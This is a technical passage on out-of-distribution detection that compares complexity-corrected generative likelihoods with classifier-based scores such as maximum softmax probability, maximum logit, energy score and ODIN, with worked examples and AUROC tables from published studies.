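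Likelihood provides some information that compressed size does not. If we flag images that compress poorly, the AUROC for SVHN is 0.077, almost the same as the 0.083 from flagging low likelihoods. For CelebA faces, the corresponding AUROCs are 0.414 and 0.621. Faces tend to compress into smaller files than CIFAR-10 photographs, yet the model tends to assign them lower likelihoods. A score that combines the two measurements can use this difference.

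### From file sizes to probabilities

A code assigns a string of bits to each possible image. Suppose there are only four images, with the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111. No code is the beginning of another, so a decoder always knows where one image ends. For any such code, the sum of 2 to the power of minus each length is at most 1. Here the lengths are 1, 2, 3 and 3, and the sum is

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1

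We can therefore treat the code as a probability distribution in which an image of length L(x) has probability

p₀(x) = 2^(−L(x))

Conversely, for any distribution p, there is a code that uses −log₂ p(x) bits for image x, rounded up to a whole number. The negative log-likelihood is therefore the file size we would get by compressing the image with the generative model.

Serrà and colleagues subtract one file size from the other:

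S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x) = log₂ [p₀(x)/p(x)]

S is a likelihood ratio with the compressor's distribution as the alternative. A high S means the general-purpose compressor describes the image in fewer bits than the trained model does, which suggests that what the model learned in training does not apply to the image. As with a trained background model, the entropy of the OOD data cancels when S is averaged over that data.

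By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, S is optimal when OOD inputs come from p₀. Sampling from p₀ would mean feeding random bits to a decoder and keeping the images that come out, and no one expects OOD inputs to arise that way. The argument for S therefore depends on how well the compressor cancels the effect of complexity. Many random bit strings are not valid files, so the probabilities under p₀ sum to less than 1, but normalizing them would shift every score by the same amount.

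### Total bits and bits per dimension

In the formula for p₀, L(x) must be the total number of bits. Serrà and colleagues report both terms of S in bits per dimension. If all images have the same size, this divides every score by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels that compresses to 2 bits per dimension takes 6,144 bits, so p₀ is 2⁻⁶¹⁴⁴. Using bits per dimension in the formula would wrongly give 2⁻².

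The correction is valid only if the negative log-likelihood and the complexity estimate are in the same units. For an input with 3,072 dimensions, subtracting a complexity estimate in bits per dimension from a total negative log-likelihood in bits makes the correction 3,072 times too small. Mixing nats and bits causes a smaller error, since one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Here is an example with invented numbers for a model trained on animals and vehicles:

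| Image | −log₂ p(x), bits per dimension | L(x), bits per dimension | S(x), bits per dimension | S(x), total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House number on a plain wall | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1,536 |
| Typical photograph of a dog | 3.4 | 4.1 | −0.7 | −2,150 |
| Television static | 9.5 | 8.1 | 1.4 | 4,301 |

The likelihood ranks the house number as the most familiar of the three images, but S ranks the dog as the most familiar because it is the only one that the model encodes in fewer bits than the compressor. Static gets the highest S because the compressor can store each value in about 8 bits, while the model assigns low probability to dissimilar neighbouring pixels and so needs many more bits to encode them.

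Serrà and colleagues suggest flagging an image when S is above zero, which amounts to choosing the more probable of the two models if both were equally likely beforehand. This threshold is risky because a good generative model may compress even unfamiliar images better than an old compressor does, making S negative for them. Flows give densities, which we have to convert to code lengths. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 256 steps, we do this by adding 8 bits per dimension to the negative log density. The addition is the same for every image, so it matters for a threshold of zero but not for one set from ID scores.

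### Results from 2019

Serrà and colleagues tested S with the FLIF compressor and two models trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives AUROCs.

| OOD images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, S | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
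| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| New CIFAR-10 images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The correction fixes the reversal on simple images and also improves detection of faces, on which the two-sided likelihood test did worse than guessing. It does little for CIFAR-100 with PixelCNN++ and makes TinyImageNet harder to detect. TinyImageNet photographs are slightly more complex than CIFAR-10 ones on average, so subtracting complexity removes some of the evidence that they are out-of-distribution. Serrà and colleagues point out that CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet share some classes with CIFAR-10, so not every image in them belongs to a new class.

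The AUROCs in the table compare OOD images with the model's own training images, which make a poor reference. The last row shows that, with Glow, S separates new CIFAR-10 images from the training images with an AUROC of 0.618, when it should be 0.5. Part of the 0.736 for CIFAR-100 therefore comes from the images being new to the model rather than from their content. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against new CIFAR-10 images would be about 0.63. The problem barely affects PixelCNN++.

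### Inputs with the same advantage over the compressor

S measures only how many bits the trained model saves compared with the compressor. In the invented example, the model saves 0.7 bits per dimension on the dog. An unfamiliar image that takes 2.0 bits per dimension under the model and 2.7 under the compressor gets the same S, although its likelihood and file size are both unusual for the training data. If S has the same distribution on OOD and ID inputs, its AUROC is 0.5.

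This is likely to happen when the model's savings come from knowledge that applies to images in general. Let g(x) be the probability of x under a very good model of all images. Then

S(x) = log₂ [p₀(x)/g(x)] + log₂ [g(x)/p(x)]

The second term compares the ID model with a general image model, as in the previous section. The first term is minus the number of bits the compressor wastes on x because it is a poor image model, and it does not involve the ID data. If the compressor wastes more bits on OOD than on ID inputs, this term makes the OOD inputs look more familiar.

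The choice of compressor can therefore decide the result, as Serrà and colleagues' AUROCs for S show:

| Model | ID data | OOD data | PNG | JPEG2000 | FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.841 | 0.493 | 0.997 |
| PixelCNN++ | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.821 | 0.687 | 0.967 |
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.787 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.794 | 0.701 | 0.863 |
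| Glow | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 0.710 | 0.875 | 0.716 |

With JPEG2000, Glow detects digits no better than chance. JPEG2000 may waste more bits on the sharp strokes of digits than on clothing, though Serrà and colleagues did not test this. S requires a choice of compressor, even though they describe it as free of parameters, and that choice changes the AUROC by half a point in the first row.

They suggest compressing each image with several compressors and using the shortest result. This made no clear difference in their tests because FLIF's result was almost always the shortest. The shortest code is also not always best for detection, since JPEG2000 beats FLIF on house numbers and TinyImageNet.

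Serrà and colleagues also report that larger generative models give a better S. For SVHN, the AUROC rises from 0.765 to 0.783 and then 0.950 as the Glow model gets larger. They label all three results as PNG, but 0.950 matches their FLIF result for the same model. Their PNG result for that model is 0.787, so most of the apparent gain seems to come from a change of compressor.

### Tests in the other direction

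Serrà and colleagues trained only on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, whose images are more complex than many of the OOD images. Later papers also trained on simpler images. Osada and colleagues used Glow with JPEG2000; Li, Wang and colleagues used a variational autoencoder with PNG; and *The Signal in the Noise* used a continuous flow with PNG. The table gives AUROCs.

| ID data | OOD data | Glow, S | Autoencoder, likelihood | Autoencoder, S | Continuous flow, likelihood | Continuous flow, S |
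|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.941 | 0.249 | 0.757 | 0.105 | 0.782 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.980 | 0.729 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.528 | 0.572 | 0.507 | 0.496 | 0.615 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | not tested | 0.278 | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.224 |
| CelebA | SVHN | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.179 | 0.077 |

All three papers confirm that S detects house numbers when the model was trained on CIFAR-10. As the previous section showed, the correction widens the gap between the averages only if OOD inputs compress into smaller files than ID inputs. In the reverse pair, the OOD inputs are CIFAR-10 photographs, which compress into larger files than house numbers, so the correction works against detection. The harm ranges from negligible with the autoencoder to an almost complete reversal with Glow.

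The condition does not explain the last row. House numbers compress better than faces in Serrà and colleagues' data, so the correction should move the averages in the right direction, yet the AUROC falls from 0.179 to 0.077. As with a trained second model, subtraction may have reduced the variation in the scores more than the gap between their averages. Since house numbers look more familiar than faces on average here, this would make them look more familiar in a larger share of comparisons.

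For CelebA against CIFAR-10, the correction helps the autoencoder and harms the flow, although both papers used PNG. Differences in image preparation may partly explain this. *The Signal in the Noise* cites a diffusion-based detector whose AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA was 0.999 when its developers enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to match the faces, and 0.502 when they shrank the faces. Resizing changes how sharp an image is, and sharper images compress less well. Resizing might also explain why Osada and colleagues got an AUROC of only 0.360 for TinyImageNet with Glow and JPEG2000, while Serrà and colleagues got 0.875.

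### Other ways to use file size

The coding argument gives file size and log-likelihood equal weight, but a detector can combine them differently. Osada and colleagues treat complexity as a separate variable. They fit a mixture of normal distributions to two numbers for each training image, its complexity and the density of its latent point, and flag new images whose pair of values has low density under the mixture. A very simple image with a correspondingly high latent density could pass a test based on the difference, but its pair of values would still be unusual.

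With ResFlow trained on CIFAR-10, this method had AUROCs of 0.935 against SVHN, 0.999 against CelebA and 0.935 against TinyImageNet. With ResFlow trained on SVHN, its AUROC against photographs of towers was below 0.6. It misses images whose complexity and latent density are both ordinary. Osada and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether it detects new classes within otherwise similar images.

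Li, Wang and colleagues keep a single score but change the correction so that unusually complex images also lose. They measure complexity by the number of components, n, needed to reconstruct an image to a fixed accuracy. If n₀ is the reference number for ID images, the correction added to the log-likelihood is proportional to

1 − |n − n₀| / n₀

With n₀ = 20, images that need 10 components and images that need 30 both get half the full correction. The correction is scaled to match the average negative log-likelihood of ID images.

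This raised the autoencoder's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.249 to 0.878 and kept the reverse pair at 0.999. But on FashionMNIST against MNIST, the AUROC was only 0.341, compared with 0.990 for S with PNG. Replacing the autoencoder's standard normal distribution of latent codes with one learned from ID images raised the 0.341 to 0.992. Li, Wang and colleagues argue that their correction never narrows the gap between the averages. That holds only if OOD images are, on average, at least as far from the reference complexity as ID images are. For example, a set of OOD images that all need exactly n₀ components would get a larger correction than the ID images.

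*Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (Rao and Moyer, 2026) applies a related correction to a different task, testing whether an image was in a generative model's training set. The test statistic is a prediction error, which should be lower for training images but is also lower for simple ones. Rao and Moyer divide this error by the image's JPEG size, because they found that the two are roughly proportional on CIFAR-10, SVHN and TinyImageNet. With other compressors, one would first have to estimate the relationship from data. Dividing by JPEG size raised AUROC by up to 15%, which is further evidence that complexity distorts such scores in recent models.

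### Brain recordings and molecules

*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports that the complexity bias also occurs outside images, in electroencephalograms (recordings of the brain's electrical activity). Completely flat segments had the highest likelihoods in the ID data, and segments with large artefacts had very low ones. The model was trained on recordings with 100 measurements per second, but it gave higher likelihoods to recordings resampled at 125, 150 or 200. A higher sampling rate makes neighbouring values more alike, which probably makes them easier to predict.

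*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025) found a more limited problem. The researchers withheld whole protein families from a diffusion model's training data, then scored molecular complexes containing them. The likelihoods ranked eight of nine datasets correctly, but the ninth, which contained simple interactions, looked in-distribution. Adding measurements of the path each input follows through the diffusion process corrected the error.

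Such data may have no suitable standard compressor, which is one of the objections *The Signal in the Noise* raises to S. A correction from the generative model itself would avoid this problem.

### Using a diffusion model's low noise levels

*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Goodier and Campbell, 2023) derives a correction from a single diffusion model. When an image contains only a little noise, the model has to distinguish the noise from fine detail to predict it. This is easy on a plain background, even if the image is unfamiliar, so the prediction error at low noise levels mostly reflects complexity. At high noise levels the fine detail is gone, and the error depends more on the overall content.

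Their score subtracts the average error over all noise levels from the average over low levels only:

R(x) = error at low noise levels − error at all noise levels

A low R suggests that an input is out of distribution. Suppose a shirt has an error of 0.30 at low levels and 0.15 overall, while a digit has 0.20 and 0.16. The overall errors are nearly equal, but R, the low-level error minus the overall error, is 0.15 for the shirt and 0.04 for the digit. The low-level error is used in place of a compressor's estimate of complexity. Because it is not the log-likelihood of a separate model, the Neyman-Pearson lemma does not apply directly.

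Goodier and Campbell used 1,000 noise levels, gave higher levels more weight, and tested several cut-offs for which levels count as low. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, the overall error had an AUROC of 0.784. R reached 0.985 when computed from the lower half of the levels, and 1.000 when computed from the lowest third or less.

For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, they report an AUROC of 0.941 for the overall error and between 0.947 and 0.964 for R. The 0.941 is hard to reconcile with their plot, in which CIFAR-10 images have a higher average error than SVHN images at every noise level. Flagging high errors should then give an AUROC well below 0.5. If they flagged low errors instead, flagging high errors would give 0.059, close to Glow's 0.083, and the correction would have raised the AUROC much more than the table suggests. They did not report results for a model trained on SVHN, the case in which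 correcting for complexity with a compressor harmed Glow most.

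## Maximum softmax probability and other scores from class outputs

The statistics so far come from models of the input distribution. Many systems already contain a classifier, and a detector can use its outputs without further training. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested the simplest such score, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), on images, text and speech in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*.

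### The original results

Hendrycks and Gimpel trained an ordinary classifier for each task and compared its MSPs on ID test data and on OOD inputs. The table gives some of their results. In the last row, the classifier labels each word as a noun, a verb or another part of speech.

| ID data | OOD data | AUROC | Average MSP on OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 0.95 | 72% |
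| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 0.91 | 56% |
| MNIST | NotMNIST letters | 0.85 | 92% |
| MNIST | Random noise | 0.90 | 91% |
| Forum posts on 15 subjects | Posts on five other subjects | 0.75 | 65% |
| Words in newspaper articles | Words in blog posts | 0.61 | 93% |

The MNIST classifier gave random noise an average MSP of 91%, so an MSP cannot be read as the chance that the label is right. Detection still worked fairly well because the classifier gave most real digits an even higher MSP.

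### How common an input is cancels out

Bayes' rule shows what the class probabilities contain:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

Here p(x|y) is the density of x among inputs of class y, p(y) is the share of inputs in that class, and p(x) is the overall density of x. Dividing the probability of one class by that of another gives

p(y=1|x) / p(y=2|x) = p(x|y=1) p(y=1) / [p(x|y=2) p(y=2)]

The overall density cancels out of the class probabilities, so if an input became a million times rarer in every class, its MSP would stay the same.

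Suppose a classifier separates two equally common classes, one distributed as N(−1,1) and the other as N(1,1). The correct probability of the second class is 1/(1 + e⁻²ˣ), so

MSP(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|x|))

The training density p(x) is highest at x = 0, but the MSP there is 0.5, the lowest value possible with two classes. At x = 10, the density is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹, yet the MSP is 0.999999998.

At a false alarm rate of 5%, the MSP test flags only inputs between about −0.10 and 0.10. It catches 96% of OOD inputs from N(0, 0.05²), which lie near the boundary between the classes, and practically none from N(10,1). The class probabilities in this example are exactly right, so a better classifier would not help.

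MSP therefore suits OOD inputs that fall between the known classes. Many unfamiliar photographs seem to fall there for image classifiers, presumably because they lack strong features of any one class. But an unfamiliar image can share the features that separate one known class from another. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell CIFAR-10's cars from its trucks and showed it dogs. The network confidently labelled many dogs as trucks, and its confidence on dogs overlapped entirely with its confidence on real trucks.

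### What the logits add

The logarithm of the MSP is a difference between two quantities that we can compute from the logits:

log maxₖ pₖ(x) = maxₖ fₖ(x) − log Σₖ exp fₖ(x)

The first term on the right is the maximum logit, and the second is the log-sum-exp, which is the energy score. Each can serve as a test statistic on its own, where low values suggest an out-of-distribution input. The table compares all three scores on invented logits.

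| Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2, 1) | 0.9995 | 10 | 10.0005 |
| (5, −3, −4) | 0.9995 | 5 | 5.0005 |
| (10, 10, 0) | 0.50 | 10 | 10.69 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.58 | 1 | 1.55 |

Subtracting 5 from every logit turns (10, 2, 1) into (5, −3, −4). This lowers both the maximum logit and the energy score by 5, but leaves the MSP unchanged because the MSP depends only on the difference between them. The maximum logit and the energy score therefore reflect the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards.

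The energy score exceeds the maximum logit by −log MSP, which is at most the logarithm of the number of classes (2.3 for ten classes). If the maximum logit varies across inputs by much more than that, the two scores rank inputs in nearly the same order.

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) compares MSP with the energy score on a Wide ResNet image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. In one example, a CIFAR-10 image had an MSP of 1.0 and an image of a house number had 0.99, but their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. Replacing MSP with the energy score reduced the average FPR95 over six OOD sets from 51% to 33%.

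The average AUROC rose much less, from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on two sets. On Textures, a set of close-ups of patterned surfaces, FPR95 improved from 59% to 53% while AUROC fell from 0.885 to 0.852. The energy score was better there for a user who can tolerate 5% false alarms, but MSP must have had more power at some other false alarm rates.

### Why the energy score need not track density

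Liu and colleagues say that the energy score is theoretically aligned with the density of the input. The argument starts from a reinterpretation of the logits by Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*. They define a joint distribution over inputs and labels as

p(x, y) = exp f_y(x) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Summing over the classes gives

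log p(x) = log Σₖ exp fₖ(x) − log Z

Z is the same for every input, so the energy score ranks inputs in the same order as this p(x). Under this interpretation, *ETran* (2023) calls MSP a biased score because it is not proportional to p(x).

But this p(x) is only defined from the logits, and ordinary training does not fit it to the density of the data. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is −log p(y|x) for the correct label y. It depends only on the class probabilities, so we can add any function c(x) to all the logits without changing the loss on any example. Doing so changes the energy score by c(x), so classifiers with the same class probabilities can rank inputs by energy in any order.

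The example with two normal distributions has two natural choices of logits. A linear classifier would use −x and x. We could also use the logarithms of p(x|y)p(y), which make the log-sum-exp equal to the true log density. Both choices give the same class probabilities and the same cross-entropy loss at every x.

| x | True density | MSP | Energy score, linear logits | Energy score, density logits |
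|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.242 | 0.500 | 0.69 | −1.42 |
| 1 | 0.226 | 0.881 | 1.13 | −1.49 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.998 | 3.00 | −3.61 |
| 10 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.999999998 | 10.00 | −42.11 |

Under the energy score, x = 10 is the most familiar input in the table with linear logits, as it is under MSP, but by far the least familiar with density logits.

Liu and colleagues reply in advance that training lowers the energy of ID inputs, which in their sign convention means raising the log-sum-exp. This is partly right. A small gradient step on the logits of one training image changes its log-sum-exp in proportion to

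p_y − Σₖ pₖ²

which is never negative when the correct class y already has the highest probability. But the loss contains no term that lowers the log-sum-exp of inputs outside the training set, and a feature that raises it for a training image will also raise it for an unfamiliar image with the same feature.

The gradients also suggest which common shift a trained network's logits end up with. The derivative of the loss with respect to logit k is pₖ − 1 for the correct class and pₖ for every other class, so the derivatives sum to zero across classes. Under plain gradient descent, the updates to the last layer's weights therefore also sum to zero across classes. Weight decay steadily shrinks all weights, which removes any nonzero sum left over from the random starting weights. The average logit then ends up almost the same for every input.

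This matters because the energy score can be written exactly as

log Σₖ exp fₖ(x) = average logit − average of log pₖ(x) over the classes

If the average logit is constant, the energy score depends only on the class probabilities. It is more sensitive than MSP to how close to zero the probabilities of the unlikely classes are, which barely affects an MSP of 0.99. This may explain how the energy score can improve on MSP without measuring density. With two classes and a constant average logit, the two scores always rank inputs in the same order.

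### Training the logits to represent a density

Grathwohl and colleagues added a term to the loss so that the logits would model p(x) as well as p(y|x). The term raises the log-sum-exp at training images and lowers it at images drawn from the model. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) explains that this kind of training requires sampling from the model. Grathwohl and colleagues started from random pixels and repeatedly moved them in the direction that raises the log-sum-exp, adding a little noise at each step. This sampling is approximate and can make training unstable.

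The table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as ID data. The joint model is the network trained with the extra term.

| OOD data | Glow, likelihood | Joint model, log p(x) | Joint model, MSP | Ordinary classifier, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| CelebA | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.62 |

Training for density avoids Glow's reversal on house numbers, but the density is a worse detector than the same network's MSP on all three sets. A classifier's score can evidently work well on images like these without tracking density, and making it track density does not necessarily improve it.

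### Many similar classes

The maximum logit has a more practical justification. Many of ImageNet's thousand classes look alike, so a classifier may divide its probability among several of them when it sees an ordinary ID image. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) argue in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* that the resulting low MSP makes the image appear OOD, when it is only hard to choose between known classes. In the table of invented logits, the image with logits (10, 10, 0) strongly resembles two known classes, while the one with (1, 0, 0) resembles none. The first image is more suspicious than the second by MSP but less suspicious by maximum logit.

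Switching from MSP to the maximum logit raised the average AUROC only from 0.901 to 0.902 on a CIFAR-10 benchmark, whose ten classes are easy to tell apart. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the switch raised the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.87 on Textures and from 0.79 to 0.83 on photographs of places, but lowered it from 0.89 to 0.79 on a kind of random noise.

With a classifier of 365 kinds of places, the average AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.86. Much of that gain came from computer-generated blobs, on which AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.98. On photographs of 69 other kinds of places, the new classes a user would most likely meet, it rose only from 0.61 to 0.64.

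Later results also suggest that the gain depends on the type of OOD data. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers with ImageNet as ID data. ImageNet-OOD contains photographs of classes outside ImageNet's 1,000, chosen to avoid overlap in meaning. Each table cell gives FPR95 for MSP, followed by FPR95 for the maximum logit.

| Classifier | ImageNet-OOD | Textures | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
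| ResNet-18 | 83% / 85% | 71% / 57% | 74% / 73% |
| ResNet-50 | 77% / 80% | 66% / 54% | 70% / 70% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 70% / 71% | 55% / 47% | 63% / 62% |

The maximum logit improves considerably on MSP for textures but barely for photographs of plants and animals. On ImageNet-OOD, MSP is slightly better for most of the 14 classifiers. There is therefore little reason to expect the maximum logit to be better at detecting new classes in otherwise ordinary photographs.

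The maximum logit is also useful when an image can have several correct labels. The classifier then gives each label a separate probability, so it has no softmax from which to compute MSP. In experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, the maximum logit reached AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.90 with two such classifiers. Applying a softmax to one of them to compute MSP lowered the AUROC by about 20 percentage points.

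### Temperature and input perturbation

ODIN, a method that Liang and colleagues proposed in 2017, keeps the softmax score but changes both the softmax and the input. It divides all the logits by a temperature T before applying softmax:

S(x; T) = maxₖ exp(fₖ(x)/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary MSP, and Liang and colleagues used values of up to 1,000. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports the view that this works by turning the softmax score back into a score on the logit scale. Expanding the exponentials for large T shows in what sense that is true. With K classes,

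S(x; T) ≈ (1/K) × [1 + (maximum logit − average logit) / T]

At a high temperature, the score therefore ranks inputs by how far the largest logit exceeds the average logit. Adding the same constant to every logit still leaves the score unchanged, so (10, 2, 1) and (5, −3, −4) get the same score at every temperature. But if training has made the average logit nearly constant across inputs, the ranking will be almost the same as ranking by the maximum logit.

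Temperature also changes how much each of the other classes affects the MSP. At T = 1, the largest of the other logits matters most, so the logits (5, 3, −5) give an MSP of 0.88 and (5, 2, 2) give 0.91. At a high temperature, the other logits matter about equally, and the MSP depends on how far the largest logit is above the average. That gap is 4 for (5, 3, −5) and 2 for (5, 2, 2), so (5, 3, −5) then has the higher MSP.

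ODIN's other step moves every pixel value a small distance ε in whichever direction raises the score:

x̃ = x + ε sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

The detector then computes the score of x̃. For small ε this is roughly

log S(x̃; T) ≈ log S(x; T) + ε × (sum of the absolute values of the derivatives)

The perturbation helps if the score responds more strongly to small changes in ID images than in OOD images. Liang and colleagues found that this is often true of trained networks, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. In the example with two normal distributions, the perturbation moves every input away from zero by the same ε, so the ranking doesn't change. Changing the temperature doesn't affect the ranking either. ODIN therefore still gives x = 10 a higher confidence score than nearly all of the training data.

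In the original image experiments, ODIN lowered FPR95 on cropped TinyImageNet photographs from 34.7% to 4.3% for a DenseNet classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and from 38.9% to 23.4% for a Wide ResNet.

These figures rely on information that a deployed detector would not have. For each OOD set, Liang and colleagues chose T and ε by minimising FPR95 on 1,000 images from that set. They report that the choice of tuning images seems unimportant. Still, *Generalized ODIN* (2020) changed the search for ε to avoid needing OOD images.

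### Uncertainty about the label

Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment of this kind addresses the underlying problem. Label uncertainty is doubt about which known class an input belongs to, while OOD uncertainty is doubt about whether the input came from the training distribution. Scores computed from logits measure label uncertainty, which fails as a substitute for OOD uncertainty when ID inputs are ambiguous or when the classifier is confident about OOD inputs.

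Li and colleagues tested ambiguous ID inputs using ImageNet photographs that human annotators had given more than one valid label, such as a picture of a desk with several objects on it. Classifiers were much less certain about these photographs than about others. Scores based on logits had an AUROC of about 0.6 when separating only these photographs from ImageNet-OOD. The result shows that false alarms will fall mainly on this recognisable group of ordinary images, but it does not describe performance on ImageNet as a whole, because the test deliberately used the hardest ID images.

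The maximum logit also had difficulty with such images, although it was meant to help with them. A likely reason is that each ImageNet training photograph has only one label. The loss therefore penalises a high logit for a second object, even one that is plainly visible, so logits like (10, 10, 0) may be rare.

Confident mistakes on OOD inputs were also common. Averaged over the 14 classifiers and three OOD sets, the FPR95 was 66.5% for MSP and above 60% for the maximum logit, the energy score and the entropy of the class probabilities. On the striped images in Textures, none of these scores did much better than guessing.

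Li and colleagues found similar failures in language. They used BART, a language model that had been trained on the Multi-NLI dataset to predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then gave it sentence pairs from SNLI, which consists of image captions, and from QNLI, which comes from questions about Wikipedia articles.

| OOD data | MSP | Maximum logit | Entropy | Energy score |
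|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 95.6% | 95.0% | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| QNLI | 82.6% | 88.4% | 82.7% | 88.3% |

Random guessing would give an FPR95 of 95%, so at this threshold the scores are useless on SNLI and only slightly useful on QNLI. The SNLI result is weaker evidence against the scores than it looks, because SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI. This makes it a covariate shift, and high confidence is justified when the model classifies SNLI's caption pairs correctly.

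### When label uncertainty is what the user needs

If the class probabilities are correct, the chance that the most likely label is wrong is 1 − MSP. In the example with two normal distributions, a classifier is wrong half the time on ID inputs at x = 0, so flagging them makes sense if the aim is to avoid wrong labels. The energy score would not flag an image with logits (10, 10, 0), even though its predicted label has only about a 50% chance of being right.

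The class probabilities a real classifier predicts are not exactly right, but maximum softmax probability (MSP) can still detect many of its mistakes. Hendrycks and Gimpel used MSP to separate correctly classified test images from misclassified ones and got AUROCs of 0.97 on MNIST, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100.

More recent comparisons confirm this advantage. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared many scores on a convolutional network and a vision transformer. MSP and other scores based on class probabilities were the best at finding misclassified ID images with both networks. When the OOD images were close to the ID data, the energy score and the maximum logit were among the best with the convolutional network.

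Claros Olivares and Brockmeier measured OOD detection after removing the ID images that the classifier got wrong, so that no score would gain or lose from flagging them. This is fair if the goal is to identify where an image came from. But an engineer who wants to stop wrong outputs, whatever their cause, would want those images flagged too, so this kind of evaluation leaves out part of MSP's value.

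MSP also remains competitive at detecting new classes. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier describe a 2022 benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues in which MSP beat more elaborate scores on most kinds of shift. The exception was new classes from a visibly different kind of data. Li and colleagues also say that simple scores such as MSP tend to match the best methods on benchmarks, but they object that even the best results are still poor.

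### Ensembles and uncertainty about the model

A single classifier can be confident on an unfamiliar input because of chance in its training. An ensemble averages the class probabilities of several networks trained from different random starting weights. If the networks disagree on an input, the training data may have covered it poorly.

The entropy of the averaged probabilities splits into two parts:

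entropy of the average = average entropy + disagreement

The average entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data, and the disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which model is right. Suppose there are two classes and two networks, and both networks predict (0.5, 0.5). The total entropy is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If one network instead predicts (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), the average prediction and the total entropy are the same, but all of the entropy is epistemic. The MSP of the average is 0.5 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty can, in principle, distinguish an ambiguous ID image from an unfamiliar one.

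But the disagreement is still about labels. Suppose two classifiers learn the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃˣ) from small samples of the two normal distributions and get a = 1 and a = 3 instead of the correct a = 2. At x = 1, they assign probabilities of 0.73 and 0.95 to the second class. At x = 10, both probabilities exceed 0.9999, so the classifiers disagree less about an input far outside the training data than about an ordinary one.

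More ID data makes the networks agree more. Li and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a model becomes certain of its parameters, and epistemic uncertainty disappears for all inputs. OOD inputs would still exist, so epistemic uncertainty cannot be the same thing as being OOD. To illustrate this, they trained a linear layer on ResNet-18 features to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and tracked the uncertainty in its weights. As the training set grew, OOD detection got worse and its performance approached that of a single classifier.

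This argument is strongest for a model like that linear layer, where enough data determines all the parameters. A large network can fit the ID data in many ways that differ elsewhere, so its uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs may remain. The ID data don't determine whether the members of an ensemble disagree on those inputs, so this depends on their architecture and training.

Ensembles can still help in practice, as they did with the bacteria discovered after those in the training data. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier tested Monte Carlo dropout, a substitute that needs less computation and runs one network 50 times with different random parts switched off. They compared the best configurations with and without dropout on a measure of how often the system accepts a wrong answer. Dropout was better on all nine test sets with TinyImageNet's 200 classes, though usually by only 2% to 6%. It was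 worse on eight of nine when the network was trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

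## Feature distances and classifiers trained on outliers

A classifier's logits leave out much of what its last hidden layer contains. A ResNet-18 with three classes turns 512 feature values into three logits, so the features can change in at least 509 independent directions without changing any logit. A score computed from the features can respond to those changes. A detector can also learn from examples of OOD inputs, called outliers, if the engineer can collect some before deployment.

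### The Mahalanobis score

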